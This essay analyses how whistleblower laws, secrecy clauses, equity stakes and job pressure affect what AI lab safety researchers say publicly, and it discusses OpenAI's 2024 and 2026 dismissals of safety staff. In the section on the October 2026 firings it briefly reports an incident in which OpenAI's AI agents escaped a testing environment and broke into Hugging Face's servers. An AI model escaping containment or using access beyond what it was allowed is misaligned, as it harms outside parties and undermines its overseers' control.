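Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but each covers particular people who give particular information to particular recipients. The main rules that matter to staff at frontier labs are these:

| Rule | People it covers | Information it covers | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Anyone who contacts the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC staff |
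| California's SB 53 | Lab employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer |
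| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The employer or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including former ones | Information suggesting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, among other things | The employer or certain regulators, and others under stricter conditions |

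The SEC's rule bars anyone from impeding reports to the agency of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In July 2024, a whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI became public. The whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the financial rewards the SEC can pay whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

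The departure agreement that Vox published allowed former staff to give information to government agencies, but the complaint covered OpenAI's agreements more broadly, and terms may have varied between them. The complaint's claims are also allegations rather than findings. It still illustrates a problem with broad secrecy clauses even where the law overrides them, because an employee who reads "you must obtain the company's consent" may not know that the term is void.

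A safety problem comes under securities law only if it also involves something like misleading investors. An employee could report that a company had told investors it tested every model for dangerous abilities when it had skipped the tests. The rule would not cover a report that the tests were honest but inadequate. Anthropic's stock market listing makes more such reports possible, since a listed company makes many more formal statements to investors. The listing also brings in a separate law that protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to their managers or to Congress.

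California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture frontier labs. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A lab may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting such a danger to the permitted recipients, or retaliate against those who do. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

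SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. That includes many safety researchers. It may not include an engineer on another team who notices that someone has altered a test result, although California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if the alteration broke the law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes the same information to a newspaper.

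Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would apply in every state and protect more people than SB 53 does, including contractors. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the case into private arbitration. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

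The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a worker could report a lab for failing to do this. Workers may go public if the authorities have not acted on a report in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public interest is in imminent danger. The protection works through the laws of EU countries, so it would probably be little help to a researcher fired in San Francisco.

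UK law, which matters most for DeepMind's London staff, voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The lifetime clause therefore could not lawfully prevent a researcher from taking evidence of a danger to the right regulator. A worker who goes to a journalist must meet further conditions to be protected. In most cases, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must either have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. It is unclear whether Liguori's criticism of military contracts would have met those conditions, and she would have had to risk a lawsuit to find out.

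### When no law has been broken

Suppose a safety researcher at a lab writes in a published essay, "I think there is a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction, and no company has an adequate plan to prevent it." The researcher reveals no private information and accuses nobody of breaking the law.

None of the US rules in the table would protect the essay. The researcher has not reported a securities violation to the SEC. SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but only if the researcher reports to an official or someone inside the company and has reasonable cause to think that the lab's own activities pose a specific and substantial danger. A forecast about AI as a whole probably does not meet that test. The federal bill has a similar requirement and does not list the public among the permitted recipients of a report. The constitutional right to free speech would not help either,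 because it restrains the government, not private employers.

The EU directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law. The UK rule comes closest to protecting a researcher who publishes a risk estimate, since it lets a worker report a likely danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. But courts require a disclosure to contain enough specific facts, and an estimate of 30% is mostly an opinion. The researcher would also have to justify publishing it instead of going to the employer or a regulator first.

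An American lab could generally dismiss a researcher for writing an essay about AI risk, because most US employment contracts allow dismissal without a reason. Researchers' freedom to make general claims about risk therefore depends mostly on what their lab tolerates. A researcher in California might have a better argument against dismissal if the essay called for a new law, because the state bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

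The law treats a specific claim in almost the opposite way. Suppose the researcher knows that the lab cut short tests it had publicly promised to complete. Telling a newspaper would probably breach a confidentiality agreement. But SB 53 requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the researcher could report the same fact to California's attorney general with legal protection. The public might not hear about the report for months, if ever, and could not tell that researcher from a colleague with no concerns.

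Legal protection also works slowly. A court may award lost pay two years after a dismissal, but it cannot easily restore a researcher's access to models or their colleagues' trust. Labs can present a disclosure as a leak of secrets, and OpenAI has given leaking as a reason for dismissing researchers.

### Evidence that such clauses reduce speech

The best evidence on whether secrecy clauses change what workers say comes from outside AI. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that limited companies' use of nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. They used reviews from Glassdoor, where current and former workers rate employers anonymously.

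They compared how reviews changed in states with the new laws and in other states over the same period, since reviews might have become more negative everywhere, for example because of the Me Too movement. If, to use invented numbers, the share of negative reviews rose from 20% to 25% in states with a new law and from 20% to 22% in other states, the comparison would attribute three percentage points to the law. The method assumes that, without the laws, reviews in both groups of states would have changed by the same amount.

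The economists found that workers shared more negative information about their employers after the laws took effect. This suggests that the agreements had been suppressing some of it, even on a website that hides reviewers' names. Publicity about the new laws could explain part of the increase by reminding people that they were allowed to complain. That would still support the view that workers had stayed quiet because of what they thought their contracts said.

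The finding makes it more plausible that contracts silence AI researchers, but the effect on them may be much larger or smaller. Glassdoor reviewers mostly describe pay, managers and working conditions, and a company would struggle to identify most of them. A researcher who criticises a lab's safety testing usually does so under their own name or is one of a few people who could know the facts, and has far more money at stake. A clause might therefore deter researchers more, though well-known ones can more easily withstand the consequences.

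Google's clause may still deter former staff from speaking, despite the company's assurance that it would not enforce it. Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara studied a different kind of contract, agreements not to work for a competitor, and found that these discouraged workers from changing jobs even in states where courts would not enforce them. Many workers do not know the law, and some would rather obey a doubtful clause than argue with a former employer. DeepMind's former staff have an advantage over those workers, because newspapers have reported that Google will not enforce the clause.

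## Estimating what equity puts at stake

A researcher whose contract and the law allow them to speak may still lose money by doing so. The possible loss depends on what they own, how much of it has vested, when they can sell it, and how a particular statement would affect their chance of losing it or the price they could sell it for. A wealthy researcher can have little at stake if most of their money is already in a savings account, where their employer can't take it back.

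### Holdings at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's stock market listing made its employee equity figures public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) draws on the final prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors. The prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. Another 1.03 billion are tied to restricted stock units, which are promises of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Valuing all of these shares at the offering price of $83 gives the $232.5 billion total, an average of about $44 million per employee.

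That average is rough. The total doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, but this would reduce it by only about $5 billion, because the average exercise price is $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). The total also includes unvested awards, which staff could still lose, and leaves out shares they already own outright.

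Holdings are also very uneven. Cameron cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the number above $100 million at 400 or more. The year a speaker joined is a better guide to their stake than the average holding.

Staff can't yet sell most of this. MarketWatch reports that current and former staff, along with non-founder directors and officers, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. The lock-up ends for other shares on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Fore reports that employees can sell a further 35% of their stock after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. By early December 2026, someone with $5 million of vested shares could therefore have sold only about $500,000 worth.

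The listing also makes insider trading law matter much more. A researcher who knows about a hidden safety failure serious enough to affect the share price generally may not sell until the public knows too, so they can't sell first and give the warning afterwards. AskFuzz's *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* describes a possible arrangement under which all staff would sell through plans set up in advance, though it is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted it. Such a plan would also make it easier for researchers to speak candidly, because their sales could go ahead on schedule whatever they said in the meantime.

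Some staff passed up an earlier chance to reduce their exposure. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a planned sale of staff shares, which SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) says was also open to former employees. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares, but the sale fell short because employees kept their shares ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg report repeated in Ben's Bites' *Sources*.

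Keeping equity suggests confidence in the company, but employees can have other reasons for doing so. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more options, because under tax rules this could greatly increase what they later gave to charity.

Less is public about OpenAI. After it restructured in October 2025, its investors and its current and former employees held about 47% of the company, but that figure does not separate staff from investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that OpenAI's listing was now expected in 2027. Until then, its staff depend on share sales run by the company.

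### An illustrative calculation

A simple estimate of what a public warning could cost a researcher has three parts:

Expected loss = (added chance of dismissal × unvested equity) + (fractional fall in the company's value × all equity) + (perceived chance of cancellation × vested equity)

The following example uses invented numbers. A researcher holds $5 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity, and is thinking about publicly criticising the lab's safety tests.

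- If the warning adds 10 percentage points to the chance of dismissal, the expected loss of unvested equity is 10% of $3 million, or $300,000.
- If the warning lowers the company's value by 0.01%, the researcher loses 0.01% of $8 million, or $800.
- If the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the company would respond by cancelling the vested equity, another 20% of $5 million, or $1 million, is at risk.

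The possible dismissal costs 375 times as much as the fall in the share price, and the possible cancellation 1,250 times as much. The warning would have to lower the company's value by 3.75% for the loss from the share price to match the $300,000 loss from the possible dismissal. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.30 on 20 November 2026, that would be a fall of about $44 billion.

The shares had closed at $97.17 the day before. A researcher with $8 million of them lost about $730,000 on paper in one day, more than 900 times the assumed $800 effect of the warning. Someone who keeps most of their wealth in a stock this volatile is unlikely to stay quiet to save $800.

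The third part depends on what the researcher believes when deciding whether to speak. It could make up most of the estimate for someone leaving OpenAI before May 2024, while the company was threatening to cancel vested equity. It should be much smaller for most current speakers. A company also has little practical way to take back ordinary shares that an employee has moved to their own brokerage account.

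A private company could take a less drastic step than dismissal and exclude a critic from its share sales. Suppose exclusion would make $5 million of vested equity worth 30% less to its owner, because they would have to wait years for cash. A 20% chance of exclusion would then mean an expected loss of $300,000, the same as from the added risk of dismissal.

Former staff often still hold shares, which is easy to miss when a newspaper says someone has left a lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules for selling shares on the first day of trading explicitly covered former employees and consultants. But former staff have no unvested equity left to lose, which changes the estimate a great deal. The table below uses the same invented probabilities.

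| Speaker | Loss through dismissal | Loss through share price | Loss through cancellation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee whose vested shares are safe | $300,000 | $800 | $0 | $300,800 |
| Current employee who fears cancellation | $300,000 | $800 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,800 |
| Former employee with $5 million of safe shares | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Former employee who fears cancellation | $0 | $500 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 |

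A former employee with $5 million of shares that the lab can't take away or freeze still has a reason to hope the lab does well, and should disclose the shares. But criticising the lab would cost them almost nothing. An interviewer who asks only "Do you own shares in the company?" would get the same answer from them as from someone who fears losing $1 million for criticising it. A better question is "Could the company take your shares away, or stop you from selling them?"

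The estimate for a current employee leaves out several things:

- **Replacement pay.** Another lab might hire a dismissed researcher and grant them similar equity, in which case they would lose much less than $3 million.
- **Growth.** If the researcher expects the shares to triple before they vest, dismissal would feel more like losing $9 million.
- **Other wealth.** A new hire with $3 million unvested and no savings has the same expected loss from dismissal as a colleague who also has $5 million in the bank, but is likely to fear it more.
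- **Dislike of large losses.** An expected loss of $300,000 is really a small added chance of losing $3 million. Many people would pay more than $300,000 to avoid that.

The calculation also covers only equity. A dismissed researcher loses a salary, colleagues and access to models as well.

### When a decision can move the share price

The share price matters more for the few people who can stop a release. Suppose an evaluation team must decide whether a new model is safe, and a halt would lower the company's value by 10%. If a negative verdict from one team member raises the chance of a halt by 50 percentage points, a member with $8 million of equity who gives that verdict can expect to lose $400,000 (50% × 10% × $8 million). That is 500 times the share-price loss in the public warning example.

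An evaluator's colleagues would lose money too. A 10% fall from the offering price would cost Anthropic's employees more than $4 million each on average. An evaluator may be willing to lose $400,000 but find it much harder to cost their colleagues millions, especially if the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

The founders have the most equity and the most power. Fore reports that each of Anthropic's seven cofounders holds a stake worth about $19.9 billion, so a 10% fall in its value would cost each about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally stand to lose, but a fall would also leave less for charity.

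A specific claim could have a similar effect if it revealed something investors didn't know, for example that a lab had faked its test results. General claims rarely reveal anything new, because investors have heard many of them. The 0.01% in the example is therefore a reasonable guess for an interview about extinction, but it could be far too low for a leaked document.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

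Some evidence from other industries suggests that equity discourages employees from exposing misconduct. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), the accounting researchers Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied the stock options granted to ordinary employees at several hundred US companies accused of misreporting their finances. They compared these grants with those at similar companies that faced no such accusation, and checked which of the accused companies had faced allegations from whistleblowers.

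Companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting, and among companies accused of misreporting, those that granted more were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. We would expect this if options discourage employees from reporting misconduct, whether or not managers intend that effect. But the researchers couldn't assign options to companies at random. A fast-growing company may grant many options and also have happier staff, who would complain less anyway. The sample also includes only companies that were eventually accused, so it can't show how options affect misconduct that nobody has discovered.

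The result applies best to a researcher who knows that a lab has misled its investors. Exposing false accounts can cause a share price to collapse, and options are especially sensitive to this. An option to buy at $50 is worth using when the share costs $60, but not after a 25% fall to $45. Anthropic's options are much safer, because they let holders buy at an average price of $2.91. The shares would have to fall about 97% from their price on 20 November before the average option stopped being worth using.

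The study applies less well to risk statements that reveal nothing new about the company. An employee who gives a high probability of extinction isn't exposing a fraud and probably won't move the share price. The study also can't show whether employees disguised their views or sincerely saw nothing wrong, because it measured whether companies faced whistleblowing allegations.

### How a stake can change a sincere judgment

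The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein examined sincere judgments more directly in experiments with colleagues, described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). The experiments used the evidence from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to act as the motorcyclist or the driver, and pairs tried to agree on a settlement. Every $10,000 in the settlement was worth $1 in real money.

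Before bargaining, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and could win a bonus for a guess close to the true figure. They also wrote down what they thought would be a fair settlement. They had no reason to bluff, because their opponents wouldn't see the answers. Although both sides had read the same documents, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award about $14,500 higher on average than people playing the driver, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher.

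In another experiment, some participants learned their role only after reading the evidence. The two sides' guesses then differed by about $6,900, compared with $18,600 when participants knew their role from the start. The share of pairs who failed to settle was also lower, at 6% rather than 28%. Much of the bias therefore seems to have come from how people read the evidence once they knew their role.

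The equity calculation can't measure this effect. The gap in the guesses was worth only a dollar or two to the participants, yet it appeared in answers they had every reason to get right. A lab employee with equity might likewise read an ambiguous test result as reassuring without weighing the money against the truth, and would then sincerely give the public a biased estimate.

The comparison with a lab isn't exact. Each participant in the experiments had an opponent and a side to argue, whereas a safety researcher's job is supposed to be finding the truth. Researchers may also spend months on a question, while the students had an hour. But practice doesn't always remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a survey in which school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania named school districts they considered comparable to their own. The districts the unions chose paid teachers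 about $700 a year more on average than those the boards chose.

All the participants in the experiments had similar sums at stake, so the results don't show whether a larger stake causes a larger bias. Belonging to one side may have mattered more than the money. If so, an employee with no equity could be as biased as a colleague with $40 million in equity.

Warning people about the bias did little. Participants who read a description of it expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. Having participants list the weaknesses in their own case helped much more, cutting the gap in guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700. A lab could ask its evaluators to write the best argument that a model is dangerous before they decide whether to approve it. A listener can ask a researcher about the weaknesses in their own view, and can also look for estimates the researcher published before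 owning any equity.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes removing this conflict of interest for the staff who judge whether a release is safe.

Readers of the essay asked whether labs could afford this. One estimated that replacing the equity of a thousand employees would cost about $600 million a year, but others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. At the same rate, fifty evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. OpenAI spent more than 200 times that much buying back staff shares in August 2026, so the largest labs can clearly afford it, though a small start-up might not be able to.

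Recruitment is a harder problem because cash doesn't grow with the company. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between the sale of staff shares early in 2026 and the listing that November. Colleagues with equity would have become far richer than an evaluator who had taken cash for similar work. A lab could offer more cash, but it can't know in advance how much would be enough. If it offers too little, researchers who care about both safety and money may work on making models more capable instead.

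Some readers defended equity because it can make a warning more persuasive inside the company. Colleagues may trust an evaluator who would lose money from a halt, as they would, and may see someone on a separate pay scheme as an outsider. Another reader replied that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that an evaluator's loyalty or personal sacrifice makes no difference. The person who had raised the objection agreed that this would be ideal but doubted that labs were close to it, and still thought they should pay evaluators in cash.

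People outside the company probably find an evaluator without equity easier to believe. Many suspect that warnings about powerful AI are advertising, and they find it hard to tell whether a warning helps or hurts the share price. An evaluator who owns no shares can at least say they don't profit either way.

The most serious objection is that researchers can lose salary as well as equity. In the illustrative example, suppose the lab replaced the researcher's $3 million of unvested equity with $3 million of extra salary over the same period. Dismissal would still cost them the salary they had not yet earned, so the expected loss from a warning would remain about $300,000. The change would remove only the exposure to the share price, which was worth a few hundred dollars.

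Cash pay therefore helps an evaluator who can stop a release much more than it helps a researcher who wants to criticise the lab in public. In the halt example, replacing the $3 million of unvested equity with cash would remove $150,000 of the $400,000 at stake. The other $250,000 would remain until the evaluator sold their existing shares. The researcher would benefit more from a promise that their equity would vest in full if the company dismissed them, or from a long period of guaranteed severance pay that didn't depend on staying silent.

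A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Founders and executives usually make the final decision on a release, so paying only the testing team in cash would leave the largest conflicts of interest in place. Anthropic has applied the principle to the trustees who can elect and remove a majority of its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it intends them to be "financially disinterested". These trustees don't run the safety tests, but they can replace directors who ignore the results.

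One reader also suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then awarding them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without other income, and evaluators short of money would be easier to influence. Another reader proposed equity that pays out only if AI proves both safe and enormously beneficial. This would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide whether it had occurred, perhaps decades later.

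### The exchange over Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The person who wrote the cash-pay essay also asked Carlsmith why he would accept equity. He argued that Carlsmith's work on Claude's character might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe, and that Carlsmith shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if he reached that conclusion.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said it could do harm in two ways. Equity might bias how he judged the evidence, or he might judge the evidence correctly and still put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He added that refusing equity wouldn't remove every such pressure, since an employee may also hesitate to risk a cash salary by annoying people.

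But he wasn't willing to turn the money down lightly. He could donate much of it, and he also wanted financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and give it up later if his role or the situation made that seem right.

This is an unusually frank account of a conflict of interest, and it lets readers allow for it. The plan's weakness is the delay. Giving up equity will probably become harder as more of it vests, and Carlsmith would have to judge whether it was distorting his views while he still held it. The experiments with the lawsuit suggest that people are poor at noticing such distortion in themselves. The plan would be firmer if it named in advance the circumstances in which he would sell or give up the shares, such as gaining a formal say over releases.

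Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that holding equity barely affected his decisions. He had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity, and he couldn't recall thinking about its value when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him, and said his friends, his surroundings and his wish to keep a respected job probably biased him much more than the equity did.

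He may well be right, which would limit what cash pay could achieve. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question might put off a few people who only want the money, but candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants.

The employee also argued that giving up his equity would hardly change his incentives. He wanted to fund much the same causes as many of his colleagues, whose combined holdings were vastly larger than his, so he would want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if he owned no shares. The same reasoning applies to some people who have never worked there. Anthropic's cofounders alone have pledged more than $100 billion to philanthropic causes. A researcher at a charity that hopes for some of that money also has an interest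 in the share price, but an interviewer who asked only how many shares they held would not learn of it.

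## Judging the pressure from present and future lab jobs

A researcher who owns no equity may still want to keep or get a lab job. Current staff could lose their jobs, while applicants have to guess whether a lab prefers people who flatter it or people who find its mistakes.

### What current staff can lose

Managers can penalize a critic in milder ways than dismissal. They can stop inviting the critic to meetings where colleagues plan a release, or give the critic's project less computing power. Someone who took the job to make a dangerous technology safer might mind these penalties more than a pay cut.

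The fear of losing influence also gives researchers a respectable reason to stay quiet in public. A researcher might think that an objection raised in a meeting could delay a release, while a newspaper article would only irritate the people who make the decision. This is sometimes true, but outsiders can't check it, and the same reasoning applies to every later release.

Labs also decide which research their employees can publish. A researcher may be free to tell an interviewer "I think this is dangerous" but unable to publish the study that led them to think so.

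### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that became public in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

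OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI was less specific, telling Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but not linking the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

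A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and described their dismissals in posts online. Their accounts differ from one another:

| Researcher | What OpenAI said, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way; nobody gave details or put anything in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
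| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

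In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on agreements between companies to keep models easy to monitor.

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused the three of breaking its policies more than once and of mishandling information in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising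 concerns". METR declined to comment.

Outsiders don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or whether any harm resulted. They also don't know whether OpenAI had a clear written rule at the time, or how it has treated other staff who did something similar. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If so, an employee could easily have broken a rule in good faith, and a manager could have sincerely thought the breach was serious.

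Both sides want to look good, so neither account deserves much trust on its own. OpenAI is better placed to settle the dispute. It may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but these wouldn't stop it from telling the three privately what they had done. Balesni invited the company to write to them with specific concerns. If it never did, that would count somewhat against it. But the differences between the three cases don't prove that OpenAI invented its reasons, since an investigation into one breach often turns up others.

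### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on methods for controlling very capable AI. Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked, and that OpenAI had not explicitly commented.

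Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview that June. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, he had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling on OpenAI's board to resign. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security. After a major security incident he sent the memo to the board, and the company reprimanded him for it. He said the company then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. In his view, the document contained nothing secret, and sharing it was normal practice at OpenAI.

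OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. thezvi points out that Aschenbrenner told only his own side and may have left things out. Both accounts may also be partly true, since managers who already found an employee tiresome may punish a breach they would have overlooked in someone else.

In both episodes, AI safety researchers showed work to outsiders in the same field, thought this was ordinary, and lost their jobs for what the company considered a breach of confidentiality. By 2026 everyone on OpenAI's safety staff could have known about Aschenbrenner's firing, so either the rules were still unclear or the three thought the work was worth the risk.

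KFGO summarised a February 2026 report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

These cases can't show whether OpenAI fires safety staff more readily than other staff. The company employs thousands of people and presumably dismisses some of them every month, but an engineer fired for mishandling files rarely makes the news. Answering the question would require comparing safety researchers with other staff who committed the same kind of breach, and only OpenAI has those records.

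### Why a firing for disclosure can discourage lawful opinions

Suppose an employee with $3 million of unvested equity wants to publish an essay arguing that labs are moving too fast. The essay contains no private information. Before October, the employee thought there was a 1% chance of being fired for publishing it. After hearing that three colleagues lost their jobs for reasons nobody will explain, the employee raises that estimate to 4%. The expected loss of equity rises from $30,000 to $120,000, even though the company's rules about opinions haven't changed.

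The lack of an explanation causes most of the increase. If OpenAI had said that the people it fired sent a particular file to a particular person, the employee could avoid doing the same and still publish the essay. Without details, the employee knows only that those people worked on safety, talked a lot to outsiders and had strong opinions. Wang drew the same lesson in public, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

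Opinion is also hard to separate from disclosure in practice. A safety researcher's opinions come partly from confidential work, so a statement such as "I've become more worried this year" may lead a journalist to ask which test result caused the change. The researcher's safest choice is to decline the interview.

Such firings may still be justified. A lab holds information that could do real harm if it got out, such as the details of a security hole or another company's private data recovered during an investigation. It can't let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share. A company will also probably let in fewer outside evaluators if it expects its staff to share more with them than it agreed to. And if OpenAI's investigation did find repeated breaches, keeping the three because they worked on safety would have shown other employees that the rules were optional for some people.

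Even a fair firing can therefore make innocent people more cautious. A lab can reduce the damage by giving written reasons for the firing and publishing clear rules for talking to outsiders. The letter asked OpenAI for such rules, and the company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI staff felt able to speak. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI according to Korbak and colleagues, signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development. This would directly affect their employers' main business. But the letter was a general statement, and a company can dismiss three people far more easily than 394, so it is weak evidence that an employee could safely criticise a particular decision alone.

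### Joshua Achiam's remark about his career

In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal post that speaking up was "possibly a risk to my whole career." He was responding to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the three-person non-profit Encode, who had accused OpenAI of using subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to intimidate its critics. Encode had worked on California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a sheriff's deputy had brought Calvin a demand for all his private communications about it. Achiam said that what Calvin described didn't look good.

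Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, also reports OpenAI's defence. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company without fully disclosing its funding, and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

Achiam kept his job, but in February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the team he led, moved its seven employees elsewhere, and made him "chief futurist". By August he was leaving, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted his departure among several from the company's safety and alignment teams. Neither report connects the reorganisation with what he had posted. It came four months later, which is a long time to wait before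 punishing someone, and OpenAI reorganises often.

The remark is better evidence of what Achiam feared than of what OpenAI would do. He knew the company well and had more standing than most of its staff, yet he thought mild criticism of its legal tactics might end his career. He may have exaggerated for effect, and he hedged with "possibly". But if he was sincere, junior colleagues with the same opinion had good reason to keep it to themselves.

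### Publication review

Companies review their employees' research before it is published, usually to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Reviewers can also hold back results that would embarrass the company. These omissions can mislead the public even if everything a lab publishes is accurate.

Suppose a team completes ten studies, five with worrying results and five with reassuring ones. The reviewers approve all five reassuring studies but only two of the worrying ones. Outsiders then see seven studies, 29% of them worrying, when the true share is 50%. Even someone who reads all seven papers carefully will be less worried than the full results warrant, although no researcher has said anything false.

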